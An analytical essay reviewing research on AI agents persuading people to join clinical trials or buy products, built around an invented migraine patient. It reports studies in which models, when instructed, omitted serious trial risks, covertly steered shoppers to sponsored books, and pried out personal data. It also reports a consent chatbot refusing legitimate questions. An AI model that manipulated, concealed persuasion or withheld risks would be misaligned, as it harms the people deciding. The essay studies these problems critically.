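An agent might also adapt to things people don't say. In Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued with them. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements and adapted its tone to them. Before they knew about this, people rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations, compared with 12 of 46 without the measurements.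 The adaptive chatbot was also instructed to respond to emotion, so we can't tell whether the measurements or the instruction made the difference. The sample was also small, so this is early evidence at best.

### From a petition to a trial or a contract

The participants in Hackenburg's experiments were all paid to talk, but people outside a survey can ignore a chatbot. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* describes an American trial in which health systems offered a chatbot to unpaid patients with a family history of cancer. Only 468 of the 1,554 patients (30%) started the chat.

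Several writers think this is why the laboratory results haven't shown up elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, we should be able to see it, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Linch (2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*) thinks AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals in the real world. Simon (2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*) expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

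These arguments apply well to elections but less well to recruiting agents. A campaign has to win the attention of people who don't care, whereas the people Grove's voice agent calls have already agreed to hear more, so they will probably stay on the line for a few minutes. They also resemble the prior supporters in the petition experiments, who were the easiest to move to action.

A more serious limitation is that the acts required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations came out of a bonus participants received for the study. Ana would give up six months and risk nausea bad enough to make her stop. Stated willingness is a poor guide to such decisions. Vohnoutka (2026), in *Would You Join A Clinical Trial?*, reports that millions of Americans say they would take part in a trial, but only about 5% do. Health experiments with chatbots often measure only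 what people say they will do. For example, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) tested whether a chatbot made people *intend* to get screened for bowel cancer.

We should therefore not expect an agent to raise trial enrolment by 20 points. But most of today's agents ask only for an appointment, and agreeing to one takes Ana about as little effort at the time as signing a petition. The petition results are probably a better guide to whether people will agree to an appointment than to whether they will sign a consent form. They probably also apply to contracts that people accept with one click and pay for later. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which up to 61% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

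All of Hackenburg's conversations took place in text, so the results may not apply to phone calls. A 294-word message takes about two minutes to read aloud, and few callers would listen to one, let alone several. A voice agent probably can't make 37 claims in a short call, so it may lose much of AI's advantage in changing opinions. It might keep its ability to get people to act, since that didn't seem to depend on information.

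A voice agent may also have an advantage that the chatbots lacked. Participants in the experiments had no prior relationship with the persuader. Hackenburg's team notes that messages within an existing relationship, such as those from a doctor to a patient, can be unusually effective. An agent that calls on behalf of Ana's headache clinic benefits from some of the trust in such a relationship.

### Experiments that measured real enrolment

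A few studies have counted people who actually joined something, but none of them tested a generative AI agent that was trying to persuade.

Savage, LoTempio and colleagues (2023), in *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research*, came closest to testing this. Families with an undiagnosed condition that looked genetic could discuss a research study with staff or go through the consent process with a chatbot. Within six months, 35 of the 54 families who started with the chatbot had enrolled, compared with 37 of the 74 who started with staff. The difference wasn't statistically significant. It would also be hard to interpret, because families chose their own route, and those who picked the chatbot, which they could use at night, may have been keener or busier. The chatbot also followed a fixed script approved by an ethics committee, so it couldn't improvise an argument.

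*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* randomly assigned 3,073 patients to a chatbot or standard care. In the chatbot group, 30% started the chat. Uptake of genetic counselling and testing was equivalent in the two groups. The trial measured real behaviour by unpaid people, but they were accepting a health service, not volunteering for research.

In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a randomised trial with 20,707 patients, AI software detected worsening cancers and triggered notifications about suitable trials. Enrolment was 2.20% with the notifications and 2.03% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software never talked to anyone, so the trial did not measure the effect of conversation. Few patients enrolled in either group, and with enrolment this low,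 an experiment needs many patients to detect a small change.

Such an experiment is feasible. In *Messaging Modality and Content for Recruitment of Research Participants*, researchers at Duke University randomly varied the wording and channel of invitations to a real study. Their ethics committee waived consent because the risk was minimal and getting consent for a test of recruitment methods would have been impractical. A committee might reasonably be more reluctant to waive consent for a test of an agent instructed to persuade.

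## What happens when an AI agent explains a clinical trial

Two studies from 2026 are closer to trial recruitment than the studies of petitions and charity donations. German researchers examined what an AI model writes about a cancer trial when asked to favour enrolment. Researchers in Miami tested how readers respond to answers about trials that a model wrote to encourage them. Neither study involved a live conversation or a decision about a real trial, so most of what follows about agents is inference.

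### Three consent texts for one cancer trial

TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* summarises a study by Rudra and colleagues (2026), who had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a first-in-human phase I cancer trial, which gives people a drug nobody has taken before. They used a standard request for one text, demanded strict neutrality in another, and asked for subtle nudging towards enrolment in the third. They then compared the texts on voluntariness, risks and discomforts, potential benefits, and scientific and social value.

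The nudged text emphasised intensive monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery between beats that can trigger a dangerous rhythm. The standard and neutral texts disclosed both of these risks.

The omissions matter most, because a patient who reads the nudged text can know that joining is voluntary and still decide without having heard of two serious risks. The emphasis on monitoring also blurs risk and benefit. Doctors watch participants in these trials closely because they don't know what the drug will do, but a sick person could easily take the extra tests as extra care, which would reinforce the therapeutic misconception. The appeal to science is legitimate, since the trial is meant to produce knowledge, but it looks worse in a text that leaves out the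 risk of bleeding.

The consent text left out bleeding, a plain failure of disclosure that anyone who compared the text with the trial protocol would catch. TU Braunschweig therefore understates the problem when it says that small shifts in language changed a lot "without changing a single fact". The emphasis on monitoring is harder to object to, because every sentence about it could be true and relevant.

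This was an exploratory study of one trial, one model and three texts. A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so we don't know how often a nudging prompt makes it drop risks. No patients read the texts, so we also don't know whether the nudged one would have made them more willing to join. The researchers asked for a nudge, so the result shows what an operator could get with one instruction. It's mildly reassuring that the text from the standard prompt included both risks. I would most like to see a test of the case in between, where the prompt requires accuracy but also sets a booking target.

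### Hospital answers rewritten to encourage people

Chuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested readers in *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*. They collected 308 questions and answers about clinical trials from the websites of 38 hospitals and health organisations, picked the 11 most common types of question, and had GPT-4o write new answers. They told it to use easy, empathetic language in no more than 50 words, and to encourage participation by giving "positive evidence" and addressing people's concerns, but didn't ask it to include the risks. One of the researchers checked the answers for accuracy.

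In May 2025, 440 US adults read either the hospitals' answers or GPT-4o's. They rated their attitudes toward taking part in a trial before and after reading, and said whether they would join one.

| | GPT-4o's answers | Hospitals' answers |
|---|---|---|
| US school grade needed to read them | 7 | 11 |
| Tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Rise in how good or beneficial joining seemed, on a seven-point scale | 0.26 | 0.13 |
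| Would join a trial, before reading | 57% | 50% |
| Would join a trial, after reading | 70% | 66% |
| Moved from "no" or "don't know" to "yes" | 16% | 18% |

GPT-4o's answers were much more positive and much easier to read, but they had almost no additional effect on people's attitudes or decisions about joining. Ratings of how good joining seemed differed by about an eighth of a point, which was only marginally significant (P = .05). A test of all five attitude measures together found no significant difference. Slightly fewer people changed their answer to "yes" after reading GPT-4o's answers, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

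Chuan and colleagues put more weight on the results for particular groups. Among people aged 65 or over, GPT-4o's answers improved attitudes by 0.87 points more than the hospitals' answers did, but that group had only 21 people. Among Black participants the gap was 0.36 points, but the test for whether the effect differed by race wasn't significant. With this many comparisons, a few differences between groups would appear by chance.

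The finding about fear is harder to dismiss. The more people feared a treatment's unknown effects, the more GPT-4o's answers improved their attitudes compared with the hospitals' answers (P = .002). That makes sense, since the prompt told the model to address concerns. But a trial's treatment can have unknown effects, and the researchers didn't test comprehension, so we can't tell whether the answers corrected exaggerated fears or soothed reasonable ones.

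A related problem is that their questionnaire counted agreement with "My participation in a clinical trial will improve my health" as a favourable attitude. Someone who strongly agrees may have the therapeutic misconception, and an agent tuned to raise the score would be rewarded for spreading it.

### Seven ways to influence someone's decision about a trial

A live agent has more to work with than a web page does. The examples below are invented.

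| Route | What an agent might do on Ana's call | Tested in trial recruitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never mention the placebo | No; one case study of AI texts, without readers |
| Emphasis | Dwell on the regular check-ups and hurry past the nausea | Mostly with imaginary trials |
| Moral appeal | Tell her that future patients need her help | Yes, in written invitations without AI |
| Reassurance | Tell her that there's really nothing to worry about | Only as part of the rewritten hospital answers |
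| Agreeableness | Go along with her guess that the new pill is better | No |
| Adaptation to her fears and symptoms | Build the whole pitch around her lost weekends | Yes, by human recruiters, but not in a randomised trial |
| Repeated contact | Ring again after she has said no | Only as reminders to people who hadn't replied |

An agent can omit something important without being told to, because a conversation follows the person's questions instead of covering everything in order as a printed form does. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Augmenting research consent* that a model may never mention a key fact if the topic doesn't come up. If Ana asks only about parking and clinic hours, she could have a pleasant, accurate call and hear nothing about the placebo.

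It's often hard to say what a fair emphasis would be. *A Personalized, Symptom‐Based Approach to Boost Research Participation in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Ceriani, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment for a study of delirium, a sudden confusion that often affects older people in hospital. Members of a community panel preferred to hear about "brain resilience" or the effect of illness on the brain. That wording is friendlier and describes the research reasonably, but it tells patients less about what the researchers are watching for.

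Moral appeals have worked poorly in written invitations. In *Messaging Modality and Content for Recruitment of Research Participants*, 8.3% of patients engaged with an altruistic message and 7.6% with one about personal benefit, a difference that could easily be chance. Social pressure may even discourage people. *Testing Behavioral Messages to Increase Recruitment to Health Research* describes an online experiment with 1,060 women, who were less inclined to join a study after seeing an advertisement with a patient's endorsement or an appeal to social norms than after seeing a standard one. But it's more awkward to tell a caller that you won't help other people with migraine than to ignore an advertisement.

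It is hard to decide how an AI agent should handle reassurance, because patients ask for it and it may be true. *RESPECT*, a research consent chatbot built by a Stanford team, is based on the view that even an accurate answer can be inappropriate if it might unduly sway the decision to take part. It is designed to refuse questions it shouldn't answer. In a test, it refused 97 of 100 such questions, some of them misleading or off topic, but answered only about 25 of 36 legitimate ones. A GPT model with the consent document in its prompt refused 90 and answered all 36. The more cautious design can therefore leave people less informed by not answering fair questions. The chatbot even avoided giving exact compensation figures when asked. The team hasn't yet tested it on participants.

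Agreeableness, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested how the framing of a patient's question affects medical answers. For questions in plain language, models' answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 75.5% of the time in the baseline condition and 71.9% when the questions were framed. The effect is small and the study wasn't about recruitment, but it matters here because people who misunderstand a trial often reveal it in a leading question. If Ana asks "So they'll give me whichever pill suits me?", an agreeable answer confirms her mistake just when she could have discovered it.

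The best evidence on adaptation comes from the delirium study, which used no AI. At first, 68 of 367 patients (18.5%) agreed to wear a device that recorded their brain activity. Recruiters then began reading each patient's record and asking the nurses about symptoms such as poor sleep, and built the introduction around what they found. If they found nothing, they talked about how badly people sleep in hospital. Enrolment rose to 58 of 188 patients (30.9%).

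Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two approaches, and recruiters may have improved with practice. A change in the mix of patients doesn't seem to explain the rise, because neurology patients had been the keenest to join and recruiters approached proportionally fewer of them afterwards. On other wards, enrolment rose from 12.1% to 29.8%.

That's a large change for a few sentences of small talk. When Ceriani and colleagues asked 25 of the later participants or their representatives why they had joined, 16 mentioned an interest in sleep. The recruiters may have finally explained why the research was relevant, or tired people may have hoped the study would help them sleep, which an observational study wouldn't do. Nobody checked which explanation was right. The risks were low, so such a mistake probably did little harm, but in a drug trial like Ana's the same technique could encourage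 the therapeutic misconception.

An AI agent could do this on every call without consulting a nurse. Some researchers see that as a way to reach people whom trials have neglected. Decentrialz lists a Mayo Clinic trial that is already recruiting 2,000 participants to test whether photo-realistic virtual health educators, offering personalised guidance, increase referrals to cancer trials. I hope the researchers also measure what people understand, because either better explanations or better salesmanship could increase referrals.

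Repeated contact is sometimes welcome. In the delirium study, 22 of the 299 patients who didn't enrol at first had asked the team to come back later, and another eight wanted to wait for their families. Ringing these people again respects their wishes. Ringing someone who has said no is different, and we can learn little about it from phone reminders to people who never answered a letter. An agent could also learn something from each call. The law professor Jennifer Bard describes a 2022 program that trained people, over a series of interactions, to prefer an option the researchers had chosen in advance. Nobody seems to have tried this in trial recruitment, and I doubt an ethics committee would allow it.

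### The call for a moratorium

*AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (Bard, 2023) calls on the US government to ban persuasive AI from research on people until someone knows how to control it. Bard begins with the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men untreated for decades. The scandal led to today's research rules, and she thinks the country owes it to the victims to keep those rules meaningful. American law does little to protect people from manipulation that stops short of deception, but the research rules forbid undue influence, and participants can't waive that protection.

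Ethics committees have to approve recruitment materials in advance, which Bard argues they can't do if software adapts the pitch to each listener. She imagines an avatar doing things a human recruiter wouldn't be allowed to do, such as looking and sounding like a prominent scientist to one person and a film star to another, or picking up the listener's own way of speaking.

Bard also worries about who AI agents will be used to persuade. Sponsors are under pressure to enrol more Black participants, and she notes that many experts attribute low enrolment to rational distrust, based on discrimination that people have experienced in health care. In the study of rewritten hospital answers, Chuan and colleagues call the warmer attitudes among Black participants promising. But if the distrust is justified, a text that reduces it without making trials more trustworthy is what Bard fears.

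Review committees don't approve human conversations in advance either. According to Allen and colleagues, committees concentrate on the information sheet and the consent form, and largely leave the conversation to the individual researcher, who seldom documents it. An AI agent produces a transcript, so its words are much easier to check afterwards than what a nurse tells a patient in private, though they are harder to check in advance than an information sheet.

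I find this reply about half convincing. A transcript protects people only if someone reads it, and by then the person may already have agreed to take part. A committee can also make reasonable guesses about how a trained nurse will behave, whereas a one-line change to a system prompt could alter every call that afternoon. Still, the reply undermines the idea that AI would spoil a conversation that committees now control.

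Bard proposes banning only *persuasive* AI, so a chatbot that reads out approved answers, as Rumi did, might still be allowed. Whether the ban would cover a model that composes its own answers depends largely on whether the model can explain a trial without promoting it. The neutral text in the German case study is limited evidence that a model can at least write that way when asked.

### A conditional yes

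Allen and colleagues would allow AI to be used in research consent under certain conditions. They accept that a drug company might program an agent to subtly pressure people, and that a human-like manner may itself be manipulative. But they think some rational persuasion is acceptable, such as when it helps people choose in line with their own values. As a rule of thumb, they say an AI agent should be no more and no less persuasive than a human seeking consent, and researchers should be as accountable as if they had held the conversation themselves.

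They consider five arrangements: AI could supplement the present process, replace the written information sheet, replace the conversation with a researcher, replace both, or be one option among several. They reject replacing both for now, partly because the public is unlikely to accept it. They recommend the last, in which people first meet a researcher and then choose the usual process, an AI conversation or both. They admit that this would take more work from researchers and committees than any of the alternatives, which removes much of the reason a busy sponsor might want AI.

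The rule of thumb has problems. Allen and colleagues concede that enrolment rates are a poor measure of pressure, because an agent might enrol more people simply by being available at midnight. It's also unclear which human should set the standard, a cautious research nurse or a recruiter with a quota. And an operator might have to weaken an agent on purpose to comply, since the AI's effect on giving in the donation experiment was more than three times that of the professional canvassers. I would rather judge the agent by what people understand and whether they feel able to refuse, and hold human recruiters to the same standard.

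### Support for the person deciding

A more ambitious defence is that AI could make people's choices *more* their own. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue that patients can have help with a decision and still be autonomous. People buying a house look at property websites, ask relatives and pay for legal advice, and the decision is still theirs. The authors call such help "scaffolding" and think conversational AI could provide it for medical decisions.

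Some of the proposed benefits are plausible. Patients hold back questions they think are trivial because they don't want to waste the doctor's time, but they could ask an AI agent without that worry. An agent could help someone turn a vague value, such as staying independent, into a view on a particular treatment. It could also explain technical information in words that the patient can take home and discuss with family.

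Allen, Levy and Wilkinson are writing about medical care, where doctor and patient usually want much the same thing. In recruitment, a sponsor's AI agent is in the position of the estate agent in their example, not the buyer's solicitor. A conversation that helps Ana clarify her values also gives the operator its best material for persuading her. If she says that she values time with her children above everything, a good adviser would ask how eight clinic visits would fit in, while an agent with a recruitment target might tell her how many good weekends she stands to gain.

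They also cite research showing that people rate their own understanding more highly when they believe that experts understand the subject and that they have access to those experts. An agent that Ana can ask anything, at any hour, might therefore make her feel well informed even about things she never asked about.

The natural answer is to give Ana an assistant that doesn't work for the sponsor. That would keep most of the benefits, and someone like Bard probably wouldn't object, but somebody would have to pay for it.

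### Empty trials and pushy humans

A moratorium on AI agents in recruitment would also do real harm if the agents could honestly fill trials that are short of participants. *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide* (Stephen, Matuluko and colleagues, 2025) reports that as many as 70% of trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research miss their original recruitment targets. A trial that enrols too few people may not be able to answer its question. If it can't, those who joined took on its risks and inconvenience for very little, and future patients lose out too.

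But trials can be short of participants for reasons other than reluctance. Almost half of the 299 patients who didn't initially enrol in the delirium study hadn't refused. Some were about to go home, some were interrupted by treatment, and others needed a relative to decide for them, but the team often couldn't reach the relative. An agent that books a better time or finds the relative could raise enrolment without trying to persuade anyone. This was one hospital study, and the obstacles will differ elsewhere, but operators could try this kind of help before persuasion.

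Defenders of AI also point out that human recruiters press people. Recordings of real consultations give this limited support. Stephen and colleagues analysed 53 consultations from three trials, which tested gallstone surgery, a lymphoma drug and radiotherapy for a brain tumour. They looked for 93 recognised behaviour-change techniques and found 21. Recruiters used about as many of these techniques with patients who joined (an average of 6.8) as with those who declined (6.4).

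Many of these techniques aren't pressure. One of the two that appeared in every consultation was information about health consequences, which recruiters must give. Prompts and cues appeared more often with patients who joined (84%) than with those who declined (38%). However, more than half of the patients who joined came from the gallstone trial, where the sample included nobody who had declined, so the gap may reflect differences between the trials.

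The clearer failing was that recruiters rarely involved patients in the decision. Consultations averaged 27.7 out of 100 on a scale of shared decision-making. Recruiters described the treatments in all 53 consultations and almost always sought consent, but explored the patient's own preferences in only 17.

Bard could fairly reply that one bad practice doesn't excuse another, especially one that software would repeat on every call. But if the realistic alternative to an AI agent is a hurried consultation like these, the agent doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. It would always have time to ask Ana what matters to her. Its instructions, which she wouldn't see, would determine whether it then used her answer to help her decide or to get her booked.

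## AI agents that recruit customers

Suppose Ana turns the trial down and looks for something to buy instead. An AI agent on a shopping site recommends an app that predicts migraines from her sleep and diet, and offers to sign her up. Nobody has to get her informed consent in the medical sense, and a contract may bind her to terms she never read. But we can still ask whether she knew what she was agreeing to and chose it freely.

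### What a customer needs to know

For a subscription, Ana needs to know the price, the main terms, when it renews, how to cancel, what happens to her data and who pays the adviser. An agent can mislead her on all six without saying anything false, as in this invented example:

| | What the agent tells Ana | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The first month is free | Every later month costs $30 |
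| Terms | The app forecasts attacks | The forecasts need a $90 wristband |
| Renewal | She won't have to do anything after signing up | The plan renews every year unless she stops it |
| Cancellation | She can cancel whenever she likes | She still has to pay for the rest of the year |
| Data | Nobody outside the company sees her diary | The company uses it to decide what to sell her next |
| Adviser | This is the app it would recommend | The app's maker pays for each sign-up |

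The app that was free to start costs Ana $420 in its first year, which is eleven months at $30 plus the wristband.

The last row affects how Ana should interpret the others. People discount what salespeople say about their own products, but if Ana thinks the agent is comparing apps on her behalf, she has no reason to discount what it says.

### A bookseller's chatbot with hidden sponsors

The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested what happens when an adviser has a sponsor. In January and February 2026, Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton University asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 books to receive after the study. Software randomly selected one in five of the books people saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest, and people choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the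 time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. In the placement condition, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three chatbot conditions, the system prompt included instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these conditions added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and another added instructions to keep people from noticing.

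| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1, before and after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
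| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The gap of 4.4 percentage points between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, and the five models didn't differ significantly.

The model was bluntly instructed to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and never disclose this, and was told that participants had agreed to be deceived. A commercial operator might get weaker results with a milder prompt or a model that refused to comply. The experiment shows that a seller can influence shoppers more than most of them would expect by instructing a model to do so.

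The models praised nearly every sponsored book highly, so praise couldn't explain why only some conversations led people to choose it. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the model had hedged about the other four or described them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely made outright false claims. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the link between tactics and choices is only a correlation, and the model may have responded differently to readers who were already keen on the sponsored book.

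If the pattern is real, a fact-checker would miss most of the steering, because an agent can describe one app in four warm sentences and every other app in half a line without saying anything false. In trial recruitment, the option that gets half a line could be Ana's current treatment.

Models that had to avoid suspicion described the books more even-handedly, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. That share was still about twice what chance would produce.

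### What the label did, and who noticed

The label and the warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. The labelled condition also ran in February and the unlabelled one in January, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. More than half of the people who had been warned chose a sponsored book. The label identified the sponsored books but not the sentences meant to sell them, and the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

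The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias, then asked anyone who said yes to pick out the favoured books. Detection accuracy is the share of their picks that were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who noticed nothing. In the main persuasion condition, 22.3% of people noticed bias and 80.1% of their picks were correct, giving a detection accuracy of 17.9% (22.3% × 80.1%). Most people never became suspicious, but those who did usually picked the right books.

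Even the 22.3% figure overstates how well people detected bias. On the search page, 11.7% of people reported bias, but their picks were barely better than guesses, so roughly that many people will probably report bias whatever they see. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate on the search page.

The labelled condition is harder to interpret because only 39.9% of people reported bias, even though they had been warned that the chatbot would promote some of the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Alternatively, some people may not call it bias when a seller openly promotes something, in which case the low figure partly reflects the wording of the question.

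### Does keeping the book make the persuasion harmless?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, but only 30% to 39% of people kept theirs, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. This time 97 people switched from the book to the dollar, and 17 switched the other way. In the three persuasion conditions, roughly one in six of those who had kept a book gave it up, compared with one in 13 on the search page.

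Most keepers therefore stood by their choice, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. The persuasion may well not have harmed these readers. The catalogue came from lists of popular books, and the software had picked all five books to fit the request, so the sponsored one might have suited people as well as the other four. Participants in the persuasion conditions were also about as confident as everyone else that their book was a good fit.

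But lasting influence would produce the same result. People learned that a book had a sponsor, but nobody corrected the description that had persuaded them to choose it or gave them a fair description of the other four books. Someone who still believed the original description had good reason to keep the book. The alternative was $1, so the test shows only whether people preferred their book to $1, not whether they would have preferred a different book. The people who kept their book also include some who had resisted the chatbot, since nearly four in ten in the main persuasion condition chose a book without a sponsor.

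Because the sponsored books were picked at random, the difference in choices can be attributed to the persuasion. About 61% of participants in the persuasion condition chose a sponsored book, and about 27% would have done so without the persuasion, so around a third ended up with a different book because of what the chatbot wrote. A better test of whether they minded would be to show them neutral descriptions of all five books and let them choose again. A fall in the sponsored share back towards 27% would mean that the choices had depended on the slanted descriptions, while a share still near 61% would mean that the influence had outlasted the correction.

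Which of these is true hardly matters for a free book, but it matters a good deal for Ana's app. A customer who stays content with a $420 mistake won't complain, and the seller could cite her contentment as evidence that she chose well.

### Chatbots that draw out personal information

Customers also give chatbots information, and a chatbot can ask for more than the task requires. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, had 84 people talk about ordinary tasks to chatbots that had hidden instructions to obtain personal details. With no particular strategy, the chatbots got private information in 54.8% of cases. When they used persuasive strategies to get a specific kind of detail, disclosure of it roughly tripled, rising by 205.4%. The version that adapted its strategy to the person succeeded 73.3% of the time.

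Users didn't notice any of this, and rated the prying chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. Many assumed a chatbot was asking questions because it needed the answers to give good advice. The study was small and the results depended on the task, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

When an agent asks a question in a screening call, people assume it needs the answer, and they are usually right. An agent has to ask Ana how often she has attacks to tell whether she qualifies for a migraine trial, and necessary questions like this make it harder for her to notice one that serves some other purpose. If she mentions that she has lost nine days of work this year, a trial's staff could use that to judge how severe her migraines are, and she may have agreed to this. The app's seller could also use it to judge how much she would pay, which she has not agreed to.

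### Flattery, padding and the long goodbye

People can easily spot some sales tactics when asked to look for them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one manipulative, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. In one pair, a user asked what colour of light helps with falling asleep, and the manipulative reply also recommended particular lamps and gave their prices. Thirty-one participants (91%) recognised this as manipulation. Only 19 (56%) recognised needless length or extra questions that prolong a chat, and 17 (50%) recognised excessive flattery.

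In the lamp study, 91% of people caught the advertisement, while only 22.3% of the book buyers noticed anything wrong with the bookseller's chatbot. The advertisement was easier to catch because nobody had asked for a lamp and participants could compare the reply with a neutral one. The book buyers had asked for recommendations, and each saw only one version. Customers are normally in the same position, so 22.3% is the better guide to how many would notice something wrong.

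Participants who missed a tactic often mistook it for politeness. In another pair, the chatbot praised a user for giving up prescribed medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming". How well people thought they understood AI had no clear relationship with what they noticed.

Researchers call manipulative designs like these dark patterns, a term first used for websites. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier website experiment in which mild dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. A seller who wants sign-ups without complaints therefore has a reason to use mild pressure, which people are least likely to notice.

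Padding can also make it harder for customers to leave. Shi and colleagues based the padding category on obstruction, an older dark pattern that prolongs people's effort for the provider's benefit, but they didn't test whether padding keeps customers from cancelling.

Padding the replies could also backfire. One participant called the padded reply "pointless", and a seller who measures only how long people stay in a chat could end up with an agent that annoys customers so much that they leave for good.

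If Ana tells the migraine app's agent that she wants to cancel, offering her half price is honest persuasion. The agent might instead ask why, then whether she's sure, then whether she has thought about losing two years of diary entries, and only then tell her how to cancel. Each question makes it harder to leave, whereas a nudge wouldn't change how hard either option is. The same script would be worse in a clinical trial, because it would obstruct participants' right to withdraw.

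### Advertising inside AI assistants

ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode now carry advertising, though it is mostly milder than the bookseller's chatbot. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 to American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and low-cost Go tier, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by late August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads were in 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers.

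ChatGPT's software can choose an ad using the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats, and the ads they have responded to before. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation before advertisers' bids compete. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats. At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from the topics of politics and health, and from users it believed to be under 18.

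The ads appear outside the answer. If OpenAI keeps its promise that the ads don't influence the answer, they resemble the placement condition, which barely changed what people chose, and the 61% is not a valid estimate of their effect. OpenAI also reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because participants in the book experiment rated both the persuasive and the neutral chatbot at about 4.2 out of 5.

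A newer format is closer to a recruiting agent. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes such an agent answering questions, recommending products and collecting details of possible customers. The Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) adds that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

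The labelled condition of the book experiment is the nearest comparison, though only a loose one. The bookseller's chatbot appeared to be weighing up five books for the reader. Someone who clicks on a mattress company's ad knows whose agent they're talking to, which should make them more sceptical. But the company's agent looks much like the assistant they were just using, so some of their trust in the assistant may carry over. An experiment could measure this by giving one group the sales agent inside ChatGPT and another group the same agent on the company's website.

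Google is also adding ads to its AI products. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reports an analysis in which advertisers were rarely among the sources for the AI's answers. This is consistent with Google keeping ads separate from answers, but the analysis didn't test whether an ad changes an answer's wording. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended the ads to ten more countries and began placing them under follow-up questions in the United States. Google also plans to put ads in its Gemini app and to use people's conversations to identify when they might buy something, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

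### Which findings apply to trial participants

A poor choice usually does more harm in a trial than in a sale. Someone who chose badly in the book experiment wasted a few evenings reading, while Ana could feel sick for six months. But a bad loan can do more damage than a study that only asks people to fill in a questionnaire.

It's less obvious which kind of agreement is easier to undo. Ana can leave a clinical trial at any time and owe nothing, but leaving won't undo any side effects she has had. The app's annual plan commits her to a year of payments, though she can replace the money.

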